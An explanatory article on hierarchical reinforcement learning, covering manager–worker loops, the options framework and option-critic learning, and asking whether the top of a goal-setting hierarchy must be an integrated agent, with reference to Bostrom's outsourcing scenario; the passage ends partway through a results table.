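# Manager–worker decomposition in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and whether layered goal-setting needs an integrated agent at the top

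## How reinforcement learning works and why it is split into levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that number over time, without being shown the right answers. Engineers have applied the method to problems including backgammon, Go, robot control and energy storage.

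Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides such a program into levels. A higher level, the manager, chooses a goal for the next stretch of time, and a lower level, the worker, chooses the individual actions to achieve it. Both are parts of one program, often just two neural networks (adjustable mathematical functions with many numerical settings). A manager can also take its goals from a higher manager, which raises the question of what sits at the top, and whether it has to be a single agent that combines the whole system's information and aims.

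### States, actions, rewards and returns

A wheeled robot, for example, might have to fetch a parcel from the far end of an office building. At each time step, the robot is in a state s, which might include its position and which doors are open. It takes an action a, such as rolling forward or turning left. The environment, meaning everything outside the learning program, responds with a new state and a reward r. The system's designer writes the reward rule, which here gives 1 for reaching the parcel and 0 at every other step. The robot's policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

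Most of the theory assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. If the robot can observe the state directly, the problem is fully observed. The problem is partially observed if, for example, the robot has only a camera and two corridors look identical, so that one image is not enough to determine what it should do.

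The program tries to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends, and it gives the program an incentive to be quick. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. γ can also be read as a survival rate, with a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the task ends.

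### Two ways to learn a policy

One family of methods learns values. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s if the program keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the program takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Values are useful because a program with the correct Q for the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

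The program has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, describe as probably the most widely used algorithm for the job, makes one small correction after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The state s′ is the one the program has just reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The step size α sets how far to move towards the new estimate. The new estimate is partly a guess, because it relies on the program's current estimate of the value of s′.

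Murphy works through an example with three squares in a column and a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom. At γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one, so the values rise toward the goal. At γ = 0, only the lowest square has any value, so the program has no guidance in the other two. At γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle square are both worth 1 because the program can always turn round later, so it again has no guidance on which way to go.

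The other family adjusts the policy directly. Let θ stand for the numerical settings of the policy and J for the average return it earns. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to nudge θ so that J rises:

∂J/∂θ = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) · ∂π(a | s)/∂θ

The outer sum runs over states, weighted by d(s), which measures how often the policy visits each state, with early visits counting for more. The inner sum runs over actions. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to how good it is, and gives priority to the states that come up most. In practice the program works from samples: it acts, observes the return that follows, and shifts the probabilities a little. As Murphy notes, these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy, while Q-learning can diverge when a neural network replaces an exact table of values. However, a single return depends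 on many chance events, so the updates are noisy and learning can be slow. Many modern systems combine the two families, using a learned value function to steady the policy updates.

### Why distant rewards are hard to learn from

Suppose the parcel is 500 steps away. Until the robot reaches it, every reward is 0 and the robot has nothing to learn from. Random wandering rarely covers a long route. For example, if a task requires the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will succeed about once in a million attempts.

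Even if the robot does get there, at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. At the start, the values of a good first move and a bad one differ by only a small fraction of that discounted reward, so even small errors in the estimates can be larger than the difference.

The reward also takes a long time to affect the estimates for early moves. If all Q estimates start at zero and the robot repeats the same successful route, the first run changes only the estimate for the final move, because only that move produced a reward. The second run raises the estimate for the move before it, and so on backwards, until the estimate for the first move rises above zero on run 500. Storing and replaying old experience reduces the number of real runs needed, but it still takes 500 separate updates for the reward to affect the first move's estimate.

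Raising the discount factor gives distant rewards more weight. At γ = 0.999, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full value. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) explains that although a low discount factor does not work when the task is long and rewards are sparse, a high one causes bias to build up in the value estimates, at least in methods that learn from data gathered under other policies.

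That build-up occurs even without discounting. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested it on an artificial combination lock, a chain of between 256 and 4,096 states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the program one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The program receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before it uses an estimate, which cuts the number of estimates that depend on other estimates by a factor of 64. The ordinary version got worse faster as the chain grew. Its estimates were far from the true values, especially in states far from the goal, even though its errors against its own targets were about as small as the other version's. Each estimate had copied the errors of the next one along.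 Bigger networks and lower learning rates did little to help.

### The two-level loop

People handle long tasks by deciding at several scales. Murphy's example is a trip from San Francisco to New York, where the traveller chooses an airline, then a way to get to the airport, and only then moves any muscles. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds the same separation into the program. With two levels, the loop runs like this:

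1. The manager reads the state s and selects a subgoal g, for instance "be at the door at the end of this corridor".
2. The worker chooses basic actions for c steps, using a policy π(a | s, g) that depends on the subgoal as well as the state.
3. In many designs, the system computes an intrinsic reward for the worker, a score for how well it met g, whatever the environment paid out in the meantime.
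4. Control returns to the manager. It treats the environment's reward over those c steps as the result of one decision, and selects again.

The number c can be fixed in advance. In the version that *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes, the manager instead waits until the worker has reached the subgoal. According to that survey, the arrangement was originally meant to make it easier to assign credit for rewards that arrive late.

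In the earlier example of the parcel 500 steps away, a manager that decides every 10 steps is 50 decisions from the reward. If it discounts by 0.99 per decision, the reward's weight is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. That is roughly ninety times its weight when discounted by 0.99 at every step.

This comparison makes the hierarchy look slightly better than it is. If the manager discounted by 0.99 for every basic step, the discounted value would again be 0.0066, however rarely it made decisions. A program with no levels also gets 0.61 by setting γ to 0.999, as above. The manager's main gain is a shorter chain of decisions. Information about the reward passes through 50 updates instead of 500, and errors have only 50 chances to compound. The worker's problem is only 10 steps long, with a reward at the end. All of this assumes that the worker can reach the doors the manager names, which it usually can't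 do early in training.

Klissarov and colleagues describe two other possible benefits. A program that commits to "go to the door" explores more ground than one that picks a random move at every step, and a skill learned for one task may be reused in the next. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another survey, cites theoretical results according to which decisions that span many steps can reduce the experience and computation a problem requires.

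Three designs differ in how the upper level directs the lower one. In the options framework, the upper level chooses among behaviours, each with rules for where it may start and when it stops. In feudal systems, a manager sets the worker a task and gives it an intrinsic reward for carrying it out. In goal-conditioned hierarchies, the upper level sets a target state, which a single worker network takes as an extra input.

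### Do the levels help?

Park and colleagues also tested programs on four simulated robot tasks: walking a humanoid through a giant maze, moving a set of cubes one after another with a robot arm, and solving a button puzzle in two sizes with the same arm. The programs learned from fixed recordings of up to a billion steps per task. Four standard methods without levels all failed completely on the cubes. Enlarging the network to 591 million adjustable parameters still did not solve all four tasks.

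Two remedies worked, on different tasks. Keeping a single level but adding up many actual rewards before using an estimate, as in the combination lock, helped substantially on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on others, including the cubes, where it was hard to get any success without the split. This is probably because the best single action for a distant goal depends on the layout of the entire problem, which is a complicated function for one network to fit. Choosing the next subgoal and working out how to reach it are each simpler. SHARSA, which used both remedies, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all four. SHARSA's upper level draws a batch of candidate subgoals from a model of the recorded behaviour and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

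This is good evidence that levels can help a program learn, but weaker evidence that they offer something other methods can't, since part of the gain came from a trick that needs no manager. The tests also gave the programs exact state information and near-ideal data, so they are weak evidence about messier settings.

### What levels are not needed for

A flat policy picks every basic action directly, with no separate part choosing subgoals. Any fully observed Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal flat policy. Murphy states the slightly stronger standard result that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

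Suppose Q gives the correct values for the best possible behaviour, and the robot chooses the highest-scoring action in every state. A manager could not improve on this by remembering that the robot is "on the way to the door", because the state already contains everything relevant to the future, so a subgoal set ten steps ago adds no information. For any hierarchy, some flat policy therefore earns at least as much return.

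Partial observation weakens this. A robot that can't tell two corridors apart from its latest camera image benefits from remembering where it was going. It needs memory for that, but a flat policy can have memory too. Murphy describes the common solution, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of past observations from step to step.

Levels can also do harm. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot a lot of learning, but if the upper level can only call that skill, the robot can't give a stuck door the push and jiggle it needs. They also warn that discovering a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one, so the effort is worthwhile mainly when the program can reuse the hierarchy across many tasks or take its structure from existing knowledge. They compare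 this to choosing a programming language. A programmer with unlimited time and a single task might do best in assembly language, but almost nobody writes large software that way.

The best behaviour never strictly requires a manager, so the case for having one rests on how it helps learning and computation. This matters for anyone looking for something indispensable at the top of the hierarchy.

The stack can also have more than two levels. The 2022 survey on intrinsic motivation describes "managers of managers", each making more abstract decisions than the one below. The worker gets its goal from its manager, which gets its own goal from the manager above it. A finite stack must therefore have a component at the top that directs the others and takes no direction from any of them, which raises the question of what that component is.

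## What would count as an irreducible, integrated agent at the top

The top component in a stack of managers could be anything from a fixed list of subgoals to something like a mind. Whether it has to be a mind is a version of a question the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised about the far future, when minds might hand over one function after another to outside specialists until no unified mind is left. Bostrom was writing about economic competition rather than learning algorithms. But if arithmetic, language and even decision-making can all move to separate modules, does anything unified still have to direct them?

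### Bostrom's outsourcing scenario

Bostrom described the scenario in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in the chapter on multipolar scenarios, where many powers compete and none controls the outcome. The competitors here are whole brain emulations, software copies of human minds.

Suppose engineers learn to isolate one faculty of an emulation, such as its numerical reasoning, and connect it to faculties from other emulations. The parts may need training before they work well together. Parts that follow a common standard connect faster and so are more productive, which creates pressure for more standardisation. An emulation can then rent its arithmetic from one firm and its eloquence from another. It can also rent an executive module, which scans its goals and manages its resources better than it could itself. Emulations that prefer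 to do their own thinking are less efficient, and if resources flow towards the efficient, they eventually lose out. Bostrom calls the result "an algorithmic soup". *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes it more mildly, as artificial minds becoming less and less distinct as individuals.

Bostrom leaves open whether any of this would work. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. Outsourcing would then be almost entirely unworkable, and the most efficient unit might look much like a human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident of that, so he takes the soup seriously as a possibility, though this doesn't make it likely. He also allows for units that are simpler than a human mind, far more complex, or about as complex but with a completely different design.

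He doesn't settle what would be at the top of the soup either. The executive module directs the emulation's affairs, but it works from goals it reads off its customer. The top could therefore be the module, the goals, or the customer, who hired the module and can presumably cancel the contract. If only a list of goals remains of the customer, the top is more like stored data than a mind.

Bostrom argues in his 2004 essay that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating every form of being that people care about. He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". On his account, a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement would qualify, so a singleton need not be one mind.

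People may expect a unified mind at the top partly out of habit. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that studies of very advanced AI have typically assumed a system that plays the role of a mind in a rational agent. People first developed that abstraction as an idealised model of human decision makers, so it isn't evidence about how a machine has to work, though it could still be correct.

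### What makes something an agent

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use "agent" for the learner and decision maker, as opposed to its environment. Every reinforcement learning program contains an agent in that sense, so the definition doesn't help decide whether the top level has to be one.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter definition. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

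0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would match the live one until the cheese moved and then do much worse. Kenton and colleagues make the same contrast with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

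The definition has two conditions. The system must have a chance to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials, and the change must be to how actions work rather than to what the system currently senses. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing changes the policy after training.

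*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the thermostat by a different argument. The temperature setting works as a minimal mandate, but the device only compares the current temperature with that setting and cannot judge what matters. The paper therefore classifies the thermostat as a delegated system, one step short of a delegated agent.

Other definitions are looser or stricter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" covers anything whose behaviour people can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise an objective, which would probably include many frozen policies. Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and few managers in today's hierarchies would qualify. The definition from Kenton and colleagues is the most useful of these for judging a hierarchy,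 because an experimenter can apply it by changing how the world works, letting the system learn about the change, and seeing whether its policy changes.

A trained manager with frozen parameters fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, yet it can still direct a worker well. The claim that the top level must be an agent must therefore be about a manager that is still learning, or one that replans using up-to-date information. Kenton and colleagues also note that components which aren't agents, such as separate acting and learning programs, can together form a system that is, so evidence that a whole robot behaves like an agent doesn't show that its top component is one.

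### Top-level, integrated and irreducible

A component is top-level if it directs others and takes no direction from any other component of the system. In a diagram with an arrow from each component to every component it directs, a top-level component has no arrow pointing to it. If the diagram is finite and has no loops, there is at least one such component, and there may be several. A stack of managers has no loops, so it must have a top. A system with loops may have none. *Ascended Economy?* describes a hypothetical economy in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies, and so on. If every firm there works to another firm's orders, no firm is at the top.

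The top level of a hierarchy is only a position, so something very simple can occupy it. A heating schedule might consist of two lines, "20°C from 7:00" and "16°C from 22:00". It sets the target for the thermostat, which switches the boiler on and off, and nothing else in the heating system controls the schedule.

A component is integrated if it holds the information and aims of the whole system in one place and uses them together. A log file might record everything that happens in a company, but it isn't integrated because it doesn't use that information. The chief executive of a company with 10,000 employees directs everyone and takes no orders from anyone else in management, but if she reads a ten-page summary once a week, she may have no idea why one warehouse is always late. Her chief of staff, who reads the full reports and knows what each department is trying to do, is much more integrated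 despite not being at the top.

A committee with no chair is harder to classify. The committee as a whole is the top level if it counts as one component, but no single member is. Its information is spread across its members and its aims may be inconsistent, so it can run an organisation for years without being integrated. Suppose three members rank three projects as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority therefore has no favourite, even though each member does, and the winner depends on the order of the votes.

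A component is irreducible if neither simpler parts nor a process that isn't an agent could replace it without loss of function. Whether a top level meets this test depends on its job and how well that job must be done, so anyone who calls it irreducible has to specify both. For example, a shop could toss a coin each day to decide which of two employees works. The coin does everything a human manager could if the aim is to share out shifts fairly and unpredictably, but it picks the wrong person half the time if the aim is to have the faster packer in on busy days.

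Irreducible components can also occur well below the top. A surgeon operates on the patients the hospital assigns and knows little about the rest of the building, but no simple rule could do the surgeon's work. Conversely, a delivery-planning program might have data on every order, vehicle and deadline and still be reducible. If it covers two regions that share no vehicles or customers, two smaller programs would produce exactly the same plan.

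| Component | Top-level? | Integrated? | Irreducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating schedule | Yes | No | No |
| Coin that allocates shifts | Yes, for that decision | No | No |
| Committee with no chair | Yes, as a group | Often not | It splits into members, but a simple rule may not replace it |
| Chief executive with summaries | Yes | No | Probably |
| Chief of staff | No | Largely | Probably |
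| Surgeon | No | No | Probably |
| Planning program for two separate regions | No, if a manager gives it orders | Yes, for deliveries | No |

### Agents, policies, reward functions and designers

A hierarchy can have a policy at the top without having an agent there, and the two are easy to confuse. The parcel-fetching robot's manager has a policy for choosing subgoals, but many mechanisms can produce the same policy. Bostrom, following Daniel Dewey, makes this distinction in a note to *Superintelligence*. An agent function gives an action for every possible history, while an agent program is one particular way of computing that function. One manager might look up the next door in a table, and another might find it by searching a map. As long as they choose the same doors, nobody could tell them apart by watching. If a corridor closes for good and the managers' input doesn't show the closure,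 the manager with the map chooses another route once someone corrects the map. The manager with the table keeps choosing the same door until someone retrains it or rewrites the table.

The reward function is the source of the program's aims during learning, so it seems like a natural candidate for the top, but it doesn't choose subgoals or direct the worker. If an engineer deleted it after training, a robot with a frozen policy would fetch parcels exactly as before.

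Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent. Their general rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, and the reward computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Under this rule, the manager is part of the worker's environment, because the worker can't alter its subgoal or its intrinsic reward, but it is inside the agent if the agent is the whole robot. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) treats this choice of boundary as subjective, and analyzes one learning algorithm with guarantees that stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn. Inspecting the code therefore won't show whether the manager is agent or environment in the textbook sense.

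The designer, who wrote the reward rule and decided how many levels to build, is an agent on any of these definitions. If the designer counted as part of the system, the claim about the top level would be true of every engineered hierarchy, including the heating schedule, regardless of how the hierarchy worked. It is therefore sensible to define the system as the running program and its learning rule, excluding the people. The designer's aims can also differ from the reward. Someone who only wants parcels delivered might add a small reward for entering new rooms, because this helps a program with limited experience learn faster.

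Leaving the designer out has a drawback, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, as Kenton and colleagues stress. For example, an engineer who knows the building could write a fixed list of doors that works as well as a learned manager. The list would be a simple top level, but only because the engineer had already worked out which doors to use. Whenever a simple rule does well at the top, it is therefore worth asking how much its author knew.

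None of this settles whether anything in the system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, which it describes as functional rather than phenomenal. The definition concerns what a system can do, such as generate actions towards an objective and represent their outcomes. Kenton and colleagues count a firm that adjusts its prices as an agent, but Bostrom notes that people generally assume corporations have no consciousness beyond that of their members. Conversely, the employee whose shifts depend on a coin is conscious but directs nothing.

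Bostrom's deepest worry about the soup is that it might not be conscious, leaving an advanced society with "nobody there to benefit" from its wealth. He says it is hard to know whether it would be, partly because nobody knows which structures would arise or which ones have experiences. A hierarchy might contain conscious parts or none, whether or not it has an obvious agent at the top.

### Three questions to ask of any design

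The following three questions apply the definitions above to an actual hierarchy; they do not come from the literature. The claim that layered goal-setting must end in an irreducible, integrated agent holds only if the answers are "no", "no" and "nearly all of it" for every design that works. A single working design with a different answer would refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that such an agent usually makes the best top level. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing many designs.

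The direct test of whether something other than an agent could do the top level's job is to replace the manager with a random choice, a fixed rule or a table and compare the average return before and after. The worker should be retrained with the substitute, since it may have adapted to the old manager. If the substitute does as well, the job, as measured, didn't need that manager. A worse result is only weak evidence for irreducibility, because a different substitute might have worked. The test should also include a change in the environment, such as a closed corridor, because a table may match an agent perfectly until then. Search is a borderline substitute. It can be far simpler than a trained network, but a search that uses a map the program keeps up to date may itself count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

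**Can the top level be split, or put under a further level?** The robot's manager might be split into two networks, one for the east wing and one for the west, with a simple rule for switching between them. If the return doesn't fall, the manager was not irreducible, even if each half is still an agent. Bostrom's doubt about outsourcing is relevant because parts that have to fit each other closely may not work once separated, which has to be tested case by case. Adding a level is often easier. If the building's owner installs a dispatcher that tells the robot which parcel to fetch, the old manager is no longer the top level, even if none of its network's parameters change. It therefore can't have been anything special in the manager's make-up that put it at the top.

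**How much of the system's state and aims does it hold?** This is a matter of degree. Suppose the building has 16 rooms and 20 doors, with every arrangement equally likely. The robot's room takes 4 bits, the parcel's room another 4, and the doors 20, one for whether each is open or closed. A manager that receives only the two rooms has 8 of the 28 bits. That may be enough if there is always another way round a closed door, but far too little if one closed door can cut off half the building. So we also need to check whether the manager's choices improve when it is given the missing information.

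Aims can be divided too. The robot might also have to keep its battery charged, with a separate circuit that sends it to the charger whenever the charge falls below 10%. The manager then has no information about one of the robot's main aims. When the battery is low, the manager isn't the top level, since the circuit can override it.

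## Options: a top level that chooses among behaviours

In the options framework, the upper level picks a behaviour, lets it run until it finishes, and picks again. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define such a behaviour, called an option, by three components:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start.
- The internal policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running.
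- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

An option for opening doors could start in any state with a door present. Its policy would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination probability β would be 1 once the door was open and 0 before that. β can also take values in between. An option with β = 0.1 in every state lasts 10 steps on average.

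The initiation set saves work because the policy only has to cover states in which the option can run. For example, a robot's policy for docking with its charger doesn't have to cover states in which the charger is out of sight.

In the simplest options, π and β depend only on the current state. This rules out a time limit, since the state doesn't record how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow π and β to depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing earlier. They also treat each basic action as an option that lasts exactly one step, so the upper level can evaluate "roll forward" and "go to the east door" in the same way.

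### Comparing two numbers

The rule for picking options is called a policy over options. Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which different choices can take different amounts of time. The proof follows from the definition of such a process, which requires states, choices, an expected reward for each choice in each state, and probabilities for where and when each choice ends. The options are the choices, and the environment and each option's π and β determine the rest.

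Because of this result, the existing methods for planning and learning carry over, including their guarantees of convergence. The value of picking option o in state s, and the best options from then on, is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, s′ is the state in which it stops, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum runs over the options o′ that can start in s′. The program learns these values by applying the Q-learning correction once per option instead of once per step, with the sum in the brackets as the new estimate.

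Suppose that γ = 0.9, that every step gives a reward of −1, and that the robot is in a room with two doors. Option A reaches one door in 5 steps, and the best continuation from there has a value of −2. Option B reaches the other door in 3 steps, and the best continuation from there has a value of −6.

A: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) + 0.59049 × (−2) ≈ −5.28

B: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 × (−6) ≈ −7.08

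The robot picks A, although it is the longer walk. It would pick B only if B's door were worth more than about −3.52. The top level decides only by comparing these two numbers, so it doesn't need a plan or any concept of a door.

Estimating the values is harder than comparing them. The −2 and the −6 summarise everything that can happen beyond each door, and the program may need a lot of experience to estimate them. If any part of this design is integrated, it is more likely to be the value function than the comparison.

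### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested options on a small grid of four rooms, connected by four one-cell hallways. The program can choose to move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it moves in one of the other directions instead. It has eight options, two per room, and each takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways.

In the planning test, the program had an accurate model of what each action and option does. It started with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else, then recalculated every cell's value in repeated sweeps, looking one choice ahead. With basic actions, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells were still at 0 after two sweeps. With the hallway options and a goal in one of the hallways, the program had an optimal policy for the whole grid after two sweeps.

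That goal suited the options unusually well. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could not find a route to it, because none of them stops there. When planning used both hallway options and basic actions, values spread cell by cell until they reached the first hallway, then room by room. They were nearly correct everywhere by the fourth sweep.

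The pattern was similar when the program had to learn from experience. It reached the goal much sooner with hallway options, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the program that had only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways.

Sutton and colleagues wrote the hallway options by hand, so their experiment shows how much good options help but shows little about whether a program can find them. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*, offers some evidence. Precup, Sutton and Singh picked four destinations at random in an empty grid, and the program learned an option for reaching each one during a random walk. Averaged over every possible goal, planning was still significantly faster than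 with basic actions alone. But options can also slow planning. Sutton and colleagues cite a case where this happened because the initial values were too optimistic.

### Interrupting an option

A top level that must wait for each option to finish will sometimes waste time. Suppose the robot is two steps short of A's door. Continuing is worth −(1 + 0.9) + 0.81 × (−2) = −3.52. If another option that can start from that cell is worth −3, the robot should switch.

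Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the values are correct, any policy over options can be modified to drop the current option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again, without making it worse from any state. The new policy is strictly better from any state where there is some chance of an interruption. To see why, suppose the program allows interruptions during one option only, then returns to the original policy. Runs without an interruption are unchanged, and in the others the program switches to an option with a higher value than continuing. The same argument then applies to each later option.

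They illustrate this with a program that crosses an open area using seven landmarks. Each landmark has an option that heads straight for it from anywhere nearby. Running from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruptions, the program cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. Interruption therefore removes about 72% of the extra steps and requires little more than comparing values at each step.

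A program can interrupt its options at every step, so that none runs for longer than one action. The options would still be useful, because planning with long options may have found the values much faster. A top level can thus get much of the benefit of long behaviours without committing to any of them.

### Why the top is only a position

Precup and colleagues let an option's internal policy choose among other options as well as basic actions. When the inner option finishes, it returns control to the option that called it, as a subroutine does, and the calling option then either stops or picks another.

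A policy over options is at the top level if nothing else calls it. It already has a rule for choosing, so it becomes an option itself once it has a set of states in which it may start and a condition for stopping. The parcel robot's top level, for example, picks "go to this door" options. Adding the condition "stop when the parcel is in the gripper" turns it into an option called "fetch the parcel", which a dispatcher can call. Conversely, Precup and colleagues note that an option with β = 0 everywhere never finishes, and is just an ordinary policy.

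The mathematics treats all levels alike too. To plan with an option, the caller needs only its expected discounted reward and the discounted probabilities of where it will stop. These combine simply. If option A is followed by an option that takes 4 more steps, the cost of both is

−4.095 + 0.59049 × (−3.439) ≈ −6.126,

which is exactly the discounted cost of 9 single steps. Whether those steps came from one policy or from three layers of managers makes no difference to the caller.

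An option built from other options usually needs some memory, because its next action depends on which inner option is running as well as on the state. For example, a robot arm in a given position should move differently depending on whether it is picking something up or putting it down.

### Learning both levels from one reward

Sutton and colleagues show that a program can learn the hallway options itself if it gets a score of 1 for reaching the right hallway, but they leave open where such subgoals should come from. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removes the need for subgoals. Its program learns the internal policies, the termination conditions and the values for choosing among options together, from the environment's reward alone, without the intrinsic rewards of a feudal system. The designer only has to specify the number of options.

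The "critic" in the name is a learned value function, Q(s, o, a), for taking action a in state s while option o is running. As *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes, the reward directly influences only the critic. The other parts learn from the critic's estimates.

When the program arrives in a new state s′ with option o running, it either continues or chooses again. The value of arriving there is therefore

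U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′),

where Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing and V(s′) the value of choosing again. Bacon and colleagues derive two updates from this. The one for the internal policies is the policy gradient from earlier, applied to each option separately. The one for termination is new. If φ stands for the settings of the termination conditions, the direction that raises the return J is

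∂J/∂φ = −Σ d(s′, o) · ∂β(s′)/∂φ · [ Q(s′, o) − V(s′) ]

The sum runs over pairs of states and options, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The update is a gradual version of the interruption rule. If the running option is worth 0.50 and choosing again is worth 0.53, the bracketed term is −0.03, and the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic on the four rooms, moving the goal from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. Over 350 runs, the option-critic learned the original task about as quickly as two flat programs and recovered faster after the goal moved. With four or eight options, it tended to end options near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as important. On Atari games, the option-critic with eight options beat the original version of DQN, a well-known flat program,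 on three of the four games tested.

### Two ways for the levels to collapse

If V(s′) is the value of the best option, no option can be worth more, so the bracket in the termination update is never positive. Updates can then make an option stop sooner but never make it last longer. Bacon and colleagues found that options did shrink over time, which they say is to be expected because basic actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. If options shrink to a single step, the top level chooses again at every step.

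The program can also end up using one option for everything. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same termination rule. The rule favours whichever option currently looks best, so only that option gets updated in a given state, and eventually it dominates the whole task.

The hierarchy effectively becomes a flat policy if one option does everything, because the top level then has no choices to make. The same happens if the program switches options at every step, because no behaviour lasts long enough to count as a separate level.

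Researchers have tried several regularisers, which are extra terms that push learning towards a preferred kind of solution. Bacon and colleagues add 0.01 to the bracket. This changes the −0.03 in the example above to −0.02, so the option still becomes more likely to stop, but it would change −0.005 to +0.005, making the option more likely to continue. In some experiments they also penalised every switch. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* rewards options for behaving differently from each other and ends them where the available options differ most, such as in the hallways of the four rooms. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains options to end in predictable places instead of training termination on the return.

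The original idea was that the program would learn its levels from the reward alone. With these remedies it no longer does, because the designer builds in a preference for long or varied options.

### What the extra options were doing

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, returned to the four-rooms task to find out why the option-critic improves as it gets more options. They first analysed the termination rule. If it uses the same values as the rule for selecting options, it amounts to selecting again at every step. If option selection includes exploration and the termination rule does not, the termination rule can block that exploration. In the worst case, the reward lost this way grows linearly with the length of training, whereas the loss grows only logarithmically for a program that selects again at every step.

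The next experiment compared programs in a version of the grid where each step gives a reward of −1. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal after training, with runs cut off at 1,000 steps.

| Program | 1 option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned termination | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
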